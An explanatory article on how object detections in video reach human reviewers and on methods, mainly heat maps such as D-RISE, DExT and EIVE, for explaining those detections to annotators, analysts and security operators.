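# Explaining Automated Object Detections to People Who Review Video

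## How a detection in video reaches a human reviewer

Object detection is the branch of computer vision that finds objects of chosen kinds, such as people, cars or suitcases, in a picture and marks where each one is. Software that does this, called a detector, can go through far more video than people could watch. Each detection has a box around part of the frame, a class label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Detectors make mistakes, so a human reviewer often checks the output before anyone uses it. The reviewer may be an annotator who prepares training data, an analyst who searches recordings or a security operator who handles alarms. An explanation is information that appears with a detection to indicate why the software produced it. Whether a reviewer needs one depends on what other information they have, which depends on how the detection reached them.

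### From frame to alert

Suppose someone leaves a suitcase on a railway platform, in view of a fixed camera. This example and its measurements are invented. In the simplest setup, the detector runs on each frame separately. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) divides detectors into two designs. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN pick out regions likely to hold an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. Single-stage detectors such as YOLO are faster because they predict boxes and classes straight from the image in one pass. Some explanation methods work on only one of these designs.

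Models also differ in what goes into the score. SAM 3, Meta's model for finding and following anything that a short phrase names, multiplies two numbers to get its score (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). The first estimates whether the thing occurs anywhere in the frame, and the second estimates whether a particular candidate matches it, given that it does occur. If the model gives 0.9 for a suitcase being in the frame and 0.8 for this candidate being a suitcase, the score is 0.72. A reviewer who sees only 0.72 cannot tell which number lowered it.

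Detectors commonly return several boxes for the same object, so the software needs a measure of how far two boxes coincide. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. Suppose one box around a suitcase is 40 pixels wide and 60 high, and a second box of the same size is shifted 10 pixels to the right. Each has an area of 2,400 pixels. They share 30 × 60 = 1,800 pixels and together cover 2,400 + 2,400 − 1,800 = 3,000, so their IoU is 1,800 / 3,000 = 0.6.

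The usual clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with the remaining boxes. *Modeling Nonlinear Dynamics from Videos* (2024) used a limit of 0.3 for all its footage. At that limit the weaker suitcase box is deleted, even if the two boxes belong to two real suitcases, one half behind the other, and the reviewer has no sign that a suitcase is missing. The step can also miss duplicates. A box of 20 by 30 pixels around one corner of the suitcase, wholly inside the larger box, has an IoU of only 600/2,400 = 0.25 and survives as a second suitcase. Carion and colleagues found such whole-and-part duplicates when they used SAM 3 to count objects, so they divided the overlap by the smaller box's area instead, which gives 1 in this example. Some newer detectors can work without this step. Jocher,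 Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, note that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on it, but they train theirs so that it can return a single box per object directly.

Next the software discards every detection whose score falls below a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports, but lowers precision, the share of reported detections that are correct, as *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) explains. To judge whether a detection is correct, evaluators use IoU again, this time to compare it with boxes that people have drawn. They often accept the detection if the IoU exceeds 0.5, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). A box that matches no real object is a false positive, and *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023)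 also counts a second box on an already matched object as one. A real object without a matching box is a false negative, or miss.

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of its detections with that score are correct. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), calibration often fails on new kinds of footage. Wrong or imprecise boxes get high scores, good ones get low scores, and the pattern can differ by class and object size. The calibration review cites work that found detectors miscalibrated even on the kind of data they were trained for. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), recalibrating a finished detector brought its scores significantly closer to the actual rate of correct predictions. But recalibration adjusts the scores without improving the detector itself. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous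 Driving* (2026) describes tests on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the scores while fog still made the boxes worse. According to the same paper, a threshold tuned once on old data doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions. With the same settings, the operator of the platform camera could therefore miss more suitcases in November than in July.

So far the software has only separate boxes, frame by frame. A tracker joins them into a track, which *Tetris* (2026) defines as a sequence of per-frame boxes that share an identifier. O'Shea-Wheller (2026), in *ByteTraX*, lays out the common procedure:

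1. Predict from the object's motion where it will be in the next frame.
2. Compare that prediction with the new detections, by IoU, by appearance or by both.
3. Pair the track with the best match.

The widely used tracker ByteTrack matches detections to tracks twice, first using high-scoring detections and then, for tracks still unmatched, low-scoring ones, because a half-hidden object often scores low. A track on the reviewer's screen may therefore include frames where the object scored low. When matching fails, the suitcase gets a new identity, or two nearby objects swap theirs. O'Shea-Wheller's modified tracker cut identity switches by more than 40% in tests across six benchmarks, but many remained.

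Finally, a second model that scores the whole clip, or a simple rule, determines whether a track needs human attention. For example, a rule might raise an alert if a suitcase stays still for 60 seconds with no person within three metres. Under that rule, an identity switch at second 50 restarts the clock, so the alert comes late or not at all. A false alert can happen because the detector mistook a bench for a suitcase, or because it missed the owner standing beside a real suitcase. An explanation of the suitcase detection would help a reviewer recognise the first error but not the second.

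### What the reviewer has to decide

In dataset work, the boxes reach an annotator as pre-annotations to accept or correct, rather than as alerts. The annotator has to judge whether the label is right, whether the box fits and whether the software missed anything. All of these errors matter because a later model will learn from the result. Carion and colleagues had annotators first accept or reject each outline that the model proposed, then check whether it had found every instance, and correct by hand whatever failed these checks. Models trained on those human judgments later took over much of the checking, which roughly doubled throughput and left people with the hardest cases.

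Checking can take a lot of labour. In *YouTube-BoundingBoxes* (Real, Shlens and colleagues, 2017), one person looked at five frames from each clip of about 19 seconds to see whether an object was present. Three people then went through the clip at one frame per second, another drew the boxes, and one to three more verified them. The verifiers judged at least 98% of boxes in every class correct. To find clips of rarer objects, the team had run image classifiers with low thresholds, so as not to collect only easy examples, and left people to sort the true matches from the false ones.

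When an analyst searches recorded footage, the software typically returns a ranked list of clips. The analyst must decide whether a given clip shows what they are looking for and when to stop looking. A false match near the top wastes a few seconds, but if a true match is far down the list, nobody will open it and the search fails. Research on this task is well established (the yearly TRECVID competitions centre on video retrieval and indexing), but it mostly evaluates the ranking. Even with a good ranking, an analyst who finds no match cannot tell from it whether the footage contains none.

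An operator who receives a live alert has to act on it, dismiss it or look further, perhaps within seconds. Dismissing a true alert leaves a danger in place, while accepting a false one can send armed police to a student, as happened at Kenwood High School in Maryland in 2025. Operators mostly cannot correct the software's misses, because those who see only alerts don't find out about objects that failed to trigger one.

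### Why most alerts can be false

Rare targets make the operator's job harder than a detector's accuracy figures suggest. In a made-up example, a system screens 10,000 clips, 10 of which contain the target. It flags 90% of the clips with the target and 1% of the others, so the operator has to find 9 correct detections among about 109 flagged clips.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
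|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Target absent | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All clips | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Nine of about 109 alerts are correct, or roughly 8%. Finding all ten targets would raise this only to about 9% (10 of 110). Most alerts are false because clips without the target outnumber clips with it by 999 to 1. For half the alerts to be correct, the rate of false flags would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. A higher threshold lowers that rate but also misses some of the nine targets.

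An operator who dismissed every alert without looking at it would be right 92% of the time but would miss every target the system had found. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of review, and dismissed targets and accepted false alerts should be counted separately.

The score gives reviewers limited help in telling true detections from false ones among the 109 clips. All of them have already passed the same threshold, and above it true and false detections often have similar scores. O'Shea-Wheller describes substantial overlap in all but the most tightly fitted models. Reviewers therefore have to rely on the video, which may be dark, distant or crowded, and on anything the system can show about why it raised the alert.

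### What counts as an explanation

The box, the label and the score describe the detector's output, such as a region labelled "suitcase" with a score of 0.72, but not how the detector produced it. An explanation has to give some information about that, for instance with a heat map, an overlay that colours the parts of the image by their estimated influence on the score.

Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that someone produces them by applying a separate procedure to a finished detector. Others are part of the model. The 60-second rule is a simple example of the built-in kind. The software can report that the suitcase stood alone for a minute, which is the actual reason it sent the alert, but this doesn't explain why the detector classified the object as a suitcase. Built-in explanations deserve more suspicion when the model is learned. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully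 Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, the weights by which some language models combine parts of their input. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on that interpretation.

The same paper, which is about language software, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right. An explanation that looks wrong can be more useful to a reviewer than one that looks right, as with the bench that the detector took for a suitcase. If a shadow under the seat caused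 the score, a faithful heat map colours the shadow, which looks odd and gives the operator a reason to dismiss the alert. A heat map that neatly covers the bench's suitcase-like outline looks better but gives the operator a reason to accept a false alert.

Better performance by reviewers does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, even though the highlights don't show how the system reached its answer. This weakens a common argument for explanations and means that faithfulness and usefulness need separate tests. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and so loses something, and that the useful question is whether an explanation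 is faithful enough for a given task. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still takes this view.

### Trust and reliance

Explanations are supposed to change what reviewers do, but studies often measure what reviewers feel instead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines trust as an attitude, a belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and reliance as observable behaviour, such as accepting an alert. An operator ordered to respond to every alert relies on the system whether or not she trusts it.

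Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, such as any of the hundred false alerts in the invented example. Under-reliance means rejecting the output when it is right, such as any of the nine true alerts. Reliance is appropriate when the reviewer can tell true alerts from false ones and acts accordingly. A rise in trust alone could mean that reviewers accept more of the true alerts, more of the false ones, or both.

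In video review, it is hard to measure whether the software's advice changes a reviewer's decision. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, which covered many kinds of decision, people decided before seeing the software's advice, so researchers could tell whether the advice had changed anything. With a live alert, the operator opens the clip only after the software has flagged it. If she agrees with the alert, researchers cannot tell from her decision alone whether she deferred to it or saw the object for herself. The participants also differed from working operators, since 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers.

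## Heat maps of the pixels behind a detection

The colours of a heat map usually run from blue for little influence on the model's output to red for a lot. Researchers developed the technique mainly for image classifiers, which score a whole picture for each class and draw no boxes. In 2025 Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad found that work on detectors was still scarce by comparison. Software can make a map for a detection by hiding parts of the frame and running the detector again, tracing the score back through the network, or reading out weights that the network computed along the way. The colours mean slightly different things for each method. Depending on the method, a map takes from under a tenth of a second to nearly two minutes per object. Nearly all the measurements come from single images, so how well the maps work on dark or blurred video is mostly unknown.

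### Why a classifier's map does not fit a detector

A classifier gives the explainer one number, such as the probability that a picture contains a suitcase, whereas a detector returns a list of boxes. If three suitcases stand on the platform and one of them has raised an alert, a map for the class "suitcase" will colour all three, which doesn't help the operator understand that alert. The position of the box also needs explaining, since the pixels that led the detector to label the object a suitcase may not be the ones that determine where the box's left edge falls. When software hides part of the frame to test its effect, boxes move, disappear or split, and it is no longer obvious which new score to compare with the original.

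Grad-CAM, a popular method for explaining classifiers, weights a network's feature maps (internal grids that record where learned patterns occur) by their effect on a class score. In the detector YOLOv3, a single feature map contains the output for many boxes. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) used Grad-CAM to explain the detection of one person in a group, and it highlighted everything of a similar kind.

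*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) gives a second demonstration, using images of an assembly table with several identical batteries on it. Two classifier methods, LIME and RISE, each produced one map for all the batteries. The hottest point fell inside the box of the battery in question 32% of the time for LIME, 1% for RISE, and 100% for D-RISE, the version of RISE for detectors. The dataset had only seven images, but one would expect such a gap from methods that cannot tell one battery from another.

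### Hiding parts of the image: RISE and D-RISE

RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, treats the model as a black box, which means that it uses only the model's input and output. It hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and records the score each time. A pixel is important if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible:

S(λ) ≈ 1 / (E[M] · N) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

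Here λ is a pixel, I is the image, and Mᵢ is the i-th of N masks, with 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it goes dark. ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, f is the classifier's score, and E[M] is the average share of masks that leave a pixel visible. The result is close to the average score over all masks that leave the pixel visible.

RISE uses coarse masks because hiding single pixels at random can make a network's score jump for no good reason, and there are far too many such masks to sample properly. It draws a small grid, for example 16 by 16 cells, and switches each cell on or off at random. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, softening the cells' edges, and shifts it by a random amount.

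D-RISE keeps the masks but replaces the classifier's score with a measure of how closely the detector's output on the masked image matches the original detection. Petsiuk and colleagues describe each detection by its box L, its objectness O (the probability that the box contains an object of any kind) and its list of class probabilities P.

1. Choose the detection to explain, the target t.
2. Generate N random masks and run the detector on each masked image, keeping the many candidate boxes that it produces before the usual clean-up.
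3. Compare every candidate j with the target: s(t, j) = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ.
4. Take the best match in each masked image as that mask's weight: wᵢ = maxⱼ s(t, j).
5. Add up the masks, each multiplied by its weight: H = Σᵢ wᵢ Mᵢ.

The second factor is cosine similarity, cos(P, Q) = P · Q / (‖P‖ ‖Q‖), which is 1 when two lists of probabilities have the same proportions and 0 when they have no class in common. The third factor is omitted for detectors that give no objectness score, such as Faster R-CNN. Because the factors are multiplied, a candidate scores high only if it is in the right place, of the right class and probably an object.

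Suppose the target is a suitcase and one masked image yields a candidate whose box has an IoU of 0.6 with the target's. The detector gives this candidate probabilities of 0.75 for suitcase and 0.25 for backpack, and an objectness of 0.9. If the target has a probability of 1 for suitcase, the cosine similarity between the two sets of class probabilities is 0.75 / √(0.75² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.95. The overall similarity is then 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.51. If no other candidate in that image has a higher similarity, the mask gets a weight of 0.51.

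The final step is easiest to follow with an image of four cells, with A and B in the top row and C and D below them. The weights in this example are invented.

| Cells left visible | Weight |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.6 |
| B and D | 0.2 |
| C and D | 0.1 |

Cell A is visible in the first two masks, so its average is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70. The average is (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.50 for B, (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35 for C and (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15 for D. On a heat map, A would be red and D blue. D-RISE's formula gives sums instead of averages (1.4, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3), but the colours are the same here because every cell is visible equally often.

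The example also shows why the method needs so many masks. Most of B's 0.50 comes from the mask it shared with A, and four masks are too few to separate B's contribution from A's. Thousands of random combinations gradually separate the two. Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks for most of their maps, and finer grids needed more masks to avoid extra speckle.

Even D, which contributed next to nothing, ends up with 0.15. The background of a real frame also gets a value above zero, because many masks that leave a patch of floor visible also leave the suitcase visible. Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) found in *EIVE* that only 9% to 12% of the total value of D-RISE maps lay inside the object's box. Display software usually hides these background values by stretching the colours so that the lowest value is blue and the highest red. The map then has a red spot even when all its values are low and nearly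 equal, so an operator can't tell from the colours alone whether the evidence was strong.

Because the target is only a description of a box and a class, a person can draw a box around something the detector missed and generate a map for it. In one of the team's examples, YOLOv3 had missed a backpack, yet the map highlighted its straps. The team takes this as a sign that the network had picked up useful features and lost the object later, perhaps when it deleted overlapping boxes. A map with no clear focus would suggest that the network had never learned to recognise the object. On the railway platform, an operator could use this to look into the second kind of false alert, where the detector missed the suitcase's owner, but she would first have to notice the owner herself.

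D-RISE needs only a detector's inputs and outputs, so it is suitable for closed commercial software as long as the outputs are complete. Often they are not. The standard interface to YOLOv8, for example, returns only the top class for each box, so Andres and colleagues dropped the class term and used IoU × O. A candidate in the right place then counts in full even if hiding part of the image has changed its label from suitcase to bench. The map therefore explains why the detector found an object there, but not why it labeled the object a suitcase.

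### Fewer runs, or better-placed masks

Random squares cut across objects because their placement doesn't depend on the content of the picture. D-MFPP, which Andres and colleagues adapted from another classifier method, first divides the image into segments of similar-looking neighbouring pixels, at several scales, and then hides random sets of segments. It makes the comparison with the target in the same way as D-RISE. A segment may follow the outline of a suitcase or its handle, so a map can look tidy after relatively few masks. But every image needs its own segmentation and masks, and if a segment joins an important part to an unimportant one, both get the same colour.

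In a deletion test, which hides the hottest pixels first and tracks how fast the detection fails, D-MFPP did better than D-RISE on both of the team's datasets with 500 masks. The results were split with 1,000 masks, and D-RISE did better on both datasets with 10,000. The explanations covered only 18 test images of a person working beside a robot and the seven battery images, so the number of masks at which D-RISE overtakes D-MFPP could easily be different on other data. Still, segments are worth trying for someone who can run the detector only a few hundred times per frame.

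*You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) instead looks for the smallest part of an object that is enough for the detector to recognise it. The method adapts ReX, which explains classifiers through causal reasoning. ReX scores each part of an image by its responsibility for the label. A part that is enough on its own scores 1. If the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each scores 1/5, and a part that makes no difference scores 0.

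The detector version divides every box in the image into parts, say four, and reveals the top left part of all the boxes at once, then the top right parts, and so on. If no single part is enough, it tries pairs, then larger sets. Once some combination restores an object's original label, the software throws away the rest of that box and divides the surviving parts further. It repeats the whole search with different random divisions and combines the results into a ranking of pixels. It then uncovers the pixels in each box from the highest rank down until the detector returns the original label, possibly with a lower score.

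Handling all objects together greatly reduces the number of times the detector has to run. For images with ten objects, the method needed 271 runs of YOLO, against 2,071 when the team ran ReX separately on every box. With twenty objects, it needed 321 runs against 3,864. The reduction for ten objects was smaller with other detectors, from 2,069 runs to 483 for SSD and from 530 to 170 for Faster R-CNN. The tenfold reduction for ten objects given in the paper's abstract is therefore optimistic. The team did not compare the method with D-RISE. A drawback of the early pruning is that the regions it found were larger than those of ReX, by 21% for YOLO and 53% for Faster R-CNN.

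A sufficient region may differ from the one a person would choose. For one pedestrian, the search returned a foot. This result is correct because the foot alone was enough for the label "person", but it doesn't mean that the detector made no use of the face. An image usually contains several sufficient regions, and the order in which the search tries them determines which one it finds.

The larger problem for review is that the method analyses only the pixels inside the box, although surroundings can influence a detection even when they aren't necessary for the label. Petsiuk and colleagues found, for example, that detectors use ski poles when detecting skis. Kelly and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable because the box contains everything necessary for the label, and they fault a rival tool, EigenCam-YOLO, because on average 30.5% of its hot pixels lay outside the boxes. Some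 of those pixels may have correctly marked background that the detector used. An operator who suspects that the background caused a false alert needs a method that can colour the background.

### Tracing a score back through the network

Gradient-based methods compute how much an output number would change if each pixel changed very slightly, without hiding any part of the image. If making a pixel brighter by 0.01 would raise the suitcase score by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is 0.2. The calculation is fast because it is the same one used to train the network, but it requires access to the network's internals. It also measures only the effect of tiny changes, which can differ from the effect of removing the suitcase's handle.

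Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2022), in *DExT*, apply this idea to every number that makes up a detection. If x is the image and expl is the chosen gradient method, one map explains the class and four explain the box:

e_class = expl(x, l_k)

e_left = expl(x, x_min), e_top = expl(x, y_min), e_right = expl(x, x_max), e_bottom = expl(x, y_max)

The value l_k is the detector's raw score for the winning class k, before conversion to a probability. Detectors typically predict a box as offsets from a reference position, so the toolkit converts the offsets into image coordinates before it computes the gradient. A reviewer who thinks the class is correct but the box is too wide can then look at the map for the right-hand edge alone.

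Raw gradients tend to produce grainy maps, and DExT offers several remedies. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image and can be combined with either method. A map's appearance depends on the detector as well as on these choices. With EfficientDet-D0, the four box maps sometimes matched the edges they were meant to explain, while those for Faster R-CNN had a checkerboard pattern. In underwater pictures of rubbish, the map for a wall was a thick continuous band with one network inside the detector and a set of thin horizontal lines with another. An operator could mistake such patterns for something in the scene.

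With five maps per detection, a frame with ten objects has fifty maps. DExT can reduce the maps for all objects to outlines in one picture, in the same colours as the boxes. Participants in its user study preferred simple polygons, but often rejected every version when a picture had more than nine detections.

Many detectors compute a raw score for thousands of possible boxes and discard most of them. Someone with access to the network's insides can therefore make a gradient map for a missed suitcase if one of these raw boxes roughly covers it. Padmanabhan and colleagues used such a raw output to make maps for a half-trained detector that returned no detections. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that gradient methods cannot explain a missed object because there is no output to start from, but this holds for the final list of detections and not for detectors whose raw scores are available.

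### Newer detectors: transformers and text prompts

Many recent detectors follow the design of DETR, the Detection Transformer. DETR starts with a fixed set of slots, called object queries, each of which may end up describing one object. In each layer, every query collects information from different places in the image, and numbers called cross-attention weights determine how much it takes from each place. EIVE, a method by Xiang and colleagues, turns these weights into a heat map. The network already computes the weights during detection, so EIVE needs no gradients or extra runs of the network.

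To find the query that best matches the target, EIVE multiplies each query's probability for the target's class by the IoU of the two boxes and picks the query with the highest product. It then combines that query's weights from all six layers into a weighted arithmetic mean and a weighted geometric mean. The final map is the square root of the product of the two means. For example, if two layers count equally and a patch of the image has a weight of 0.4 in both, both means are 0.4 and the result is √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.4. A patch with a weight of 0.8 in one layer and 0 in the other also has an arithmetic mean of 0.4, but its geometric mean is 0, so it practically vanishes from the map.

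EIVE is designed to have this effect because it removes scattered background, but that is a serious weakness for a reviewer looking for background influence. If the detector used the railway tracks in only one layer, EIVE would mostly erase them, so a clean map would not prove that the tracks had no influence. The doubts about attention that Jacovi and Goldberg cite for language software also apply here, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that raw attention often fails to reflect the real basis of a decision. In DETR, by the time a query attends to a location, earlier layers have already mixed in information from the rest of the picture, so a weight on the suitcase may partly carry information about the platform.

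EIVE outperformed other methods on some tests but not all. Xiang and colleagues compared it with five other methods on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, using five detectors from the DETR family. They ran deletion tests and insertion tests. Insertion tests reveal the hottest pixels first, and a higher score is better. With one of the detectors, Deformable DETR, EIVE's insertion score for the class was 0.39, against 0.31 for the next best method, and its score for the box was 0.48, against 0.29. EIVE had the best insertion score for the box with all five detectors and for the class with three. In the deletion test for the class, though, it came first with only one detector. Results on ExDark, a collection of pictures taken in poor light, followed a similar pattern.

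All these figures come from correct detections, with a score and an IoU above 0.5. They don't measure how EIVE behaves on false alerts, which are most of what an operator sees when targets are rare.

The team also propose training the detector to concentrate its attention on the object by penalizing attention far outside the box. They report that this improves both the maps and the detections. It also makes maps focused on the object less informative about the background's influence on a detection, because the penalty encourages such maps.

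Open-vocabulary detectors raise other difficulties. They find whatever a phrase describes, as SAM 3 does, and so have no fixed list of classes. Gradient maps suffer because these networks mix text and image information at several points, according to Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*. Their own method goes back to hiding parts of the image, but chooses the parts by search and not at random. It divides the picture into about 100 segments and rates any set of segments S in two ways:

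F(S) = max(IoU × score with only S visible) + [1 − max(IoU × score with S hidden)]

The first term is high if the segments are enough for the detection, and the second is high if the detection fails without them. If the suitcase's handle and front alone give a value of 0.7, and hiding them leaves only 0.1, F is 0.7 + (1 − 0.1) = 1.6. The search starts with no segments and repeatedly adds the one that raises F the most, until it has ranked them all. The resulting map covers both sufficiency, which Kelly and colleagues look for, and necessity. It can also include the background.

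For Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, Chen and colleagues report insertion scores 23.7% higher than D-RISE's on COCO and 31.6% higher on rare kinds of objects in LVIS. The gains for Florence-2, a model that writes out its boxes and labels as text, are less certain. They report a gain of 66.9% on RefCOCO, a set of objects described in phrases, but give two different figures for COCO, 50.7% in the abstract and 102.9% in the introduction. Models like Florence-2 may also lack the confidence score that the method's mathematical guarantee depends on.

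Chen and colleagues also analysed errors. They gave the search the correct box and class for an object that the detector had mislabelled or missed, and looked for a set of segments that would let the detector get it right. The segments left hidden are the likely source of confusion. An operator who has just received an alert doesn't yet know the right answer, but she could try her own guess, for example by asking which parts of the frame must be hidden for the detector to label the "suitcase" a bench.

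### What the maps cost in video

| Method | What it needs from the detector | Extra runs of the detector | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | Candidate boxes, scores, class probabilities | 5,000, shared by all objects in the frame | 70 to 170 s per image |
| D-MFPP | Candidate boxes and scores | 500 to 10,000, shared | None given |
| You Only Explain Once | Boxes and labels | 170 to 483 for ten objects together | None given |
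| DExT | Gradients from inside the network | No masked images, but one or more gradient passes for each of five maps | None given |
| Visual Precision Search | Candidate boxes and scores | About 2,550 per object with 50 segments | 63 to 118 s per object |
| EIVE | Attention weights from inside the network | None | 0.04 to 0.08 s per object |

The times come from different graphics cards and detectors, so only the large differences matter. The D-RISE figures are Petsiuk and colleagues' own, for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. The last two rows come from Xiang and colleagues. They also timed D-RISE with 2,000 masks at 18 to 56 seconds per object, and ODAM, a gradient method, at about 0.2 seconds. The number of runs for Visual Precision Search is calculated from its algorithm. Ranking 50 segments requires rating 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 sets, with two runs for each. Ranking 100 segments would require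 about 10,100 runs.

A ten-second clip at 25 frames per second has 250 frames. At 70 seconds per frame, D-RISE would take almost five hours to explain all of them. Explaining one frame from each of the 109 alerts in the earlier example would take about two hours, compared with roughly nine seconds with EIVE. Newer hardware and fewer masks would shorten the five hours considerably, but not to the few seconds a live operator has.

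Slow methods are still usable when nobody needs the map immediately. Software can prepare maps overnight for an analyst who will review recorded footage the next day, or for an annotation team that wants to know why one class keeps producing errors. For live alerts, the realistic choices are gradients or attention weights. Both require access to the network's internals, which the buyer of a closed product may not have.

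### What a reviewer can read from a map

A heat map is most useful when it shows that the detector relied on the wrong part of the image. To test this, Petsiuk and colleagues placed a coloured dot at one corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box in the training pictures and trained YOLOv3 on the result. When they later moved the dot to an empty part of a scene, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. Because they had planted the cause themselves, they could confirm that the map was right, which is seldom possible with a real false alert.

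Heat outside the box can mark useful context. When the team averaged the maps for all detected sinks, the area above the sink stood out. The annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink, but a tap is good evidence for one. Context can help or mislead depending on the scene, and a reviewer has to judge which from the video. Averaged maps show patterns that a single map cannot, so they are more useful to the people who maintain the system than to someone reviewing a single alert.

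Comparing two heat maps can help explain a specific error. When a detector drew too large a box around an umbrella, Petsiuk and colleagues subtracted the map for the correct box from the map for the predicted one, and the handle stood out as the cause of the extra length. They did the same for a television that the detector had mistaken for a microwave and traced the error to the surroundings. An annotator who has already drawn the right box could make this comparison, but it would take additional computing time.

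A heat map highlights an area but does not show what the detector took it for. In one picture from Padmanabhan and colleagues, EfficientDet-D0 labelled a dog as a cat, and the map had marks along the dog's body and the striped background. They conclude that the detector saw a long tail there. That may be right, but the tail is their interpretation, and the map would look the same if the stripes had resembled fur to the detector. Kelly and colleagues make a similar interpretation of a fish that YOLO labelled a person with a score of 0.27. The sufficient region was the upper part of the fish, and they suggest that the detector took it for red hair.

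In another of their examples, YOLO found only some of the bottles on a crowded shelf and missed most of the yellow ones, so the team suspected that colour mattered as well as shape. The region alone could not confirm this, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. They had to crop the picture and run the detector again, and even then their conclusion was cautious. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a red patch on the side of a bench knows where to look, but she has to guess whether the detector responded to the bench's outline, its colour or a shadow.

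A heat map also covers only one detection in one frame. The suitcase alert depended on a 60-second track and the absence of a person nearby, neither of which has pixels in the frame for a heat map to colour.

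## Showing which moments and movements mattered

A video model can base its output on information that no single frame contains. One frame can show a suitcase on the platform, but a viewer needs at least two to see that it has moved, and must know their order to tell whether someone put it down or picked it up.

Most methods for explaining this kind of evidence come from research on action classifiers, networks that score a short clip for each action in a list, such as "put down plate". These networks don't draw boxes, and they often receive only 8 or 16 frames of a clip. On the platform, the closest equivalent is the second model, which scores a whole clip before an alert goes out. The results apply less to the detector that finds the suitcase.

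### Why one heat map per frame is not enough

Heat maps calculated separately for each frame can be played as a video, but the red area may jump from the suitcase to the floor and back while nothing in the scene changes. Wijayasingha (2026) points out in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* that neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the influence of one event may spread thinly over many of them. Methods that read a network's internal feature maps can instead produce too few distinct maps, because many networks merge frames as they process them. For one such network, Grad-CAM produced only two different maps for 16 frames.

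Even a steady map doesn't show whether the model used an object's appearance or its movement. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen robot that recognises someone putting down a plate. The map may highlight the plate because the model recognised its appearance or its downward movement. A model that relies on appearance may fail when a hand hides the plate or when the object is a flat lid, while one that relies on movement may fail when someone lowers a different object.

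Some detectors take several frames at once, and *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (2026) sets out seven tests of whether they use them. One test shuffles every frame except the one in which the detector has to find objects. If accuracy stays high, the detector relies mainly on that one frame, and a display of important moments would have little to show. A buyer could run this test once to assess the detector as a whole, but it doesn't explain a particular alert.

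### Removing, freezing and blurring

To estimate the influence of a moment, software can change that part of the clip, run the model again and record how far the score falls, much as D-RISE does with parts of an image. If f is the score and V the clip, the influence of segment k is

influence(k) = f(V) − f(V without k)

Most video networks need a fixed number of frames, so the software has to replace the missing segment, and the replacement affects what the test measures.

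| Replacement for the segment | What it takes away | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey frames | Everything in the segment | The abrupt change may itself lower the score |
| Blurred frames | Fine detail | Movements of large shapes stay visible |
| Copies of a neighbouring frame ("freezing") | Movement, and anything visible only in that segment | Objects that stand still remain in view |
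| The same frames in reverse | The order of events | Some movements look the same both ways |

Freezing and reversing go back at least to *Interpreting video features* (2020), and freezing has since become common. Wijayasingha measured how much different replacement frames changed a network's class probabilities on Something-Something V2, a dataset of clips of people handling objects. Copies of earlier frames changed them a little over half as much as black frames did. This is a point in favour of freezing, since a test should not lower the score just by showing the network unfamiliar images. But a replacement can also cause little change because it leaves the evidence in place. If a suitcase stands still throughout a clip, freezing any part of the clip leaves the suitcase in view, and the score may barely fall even though the model depends on the suitcase.

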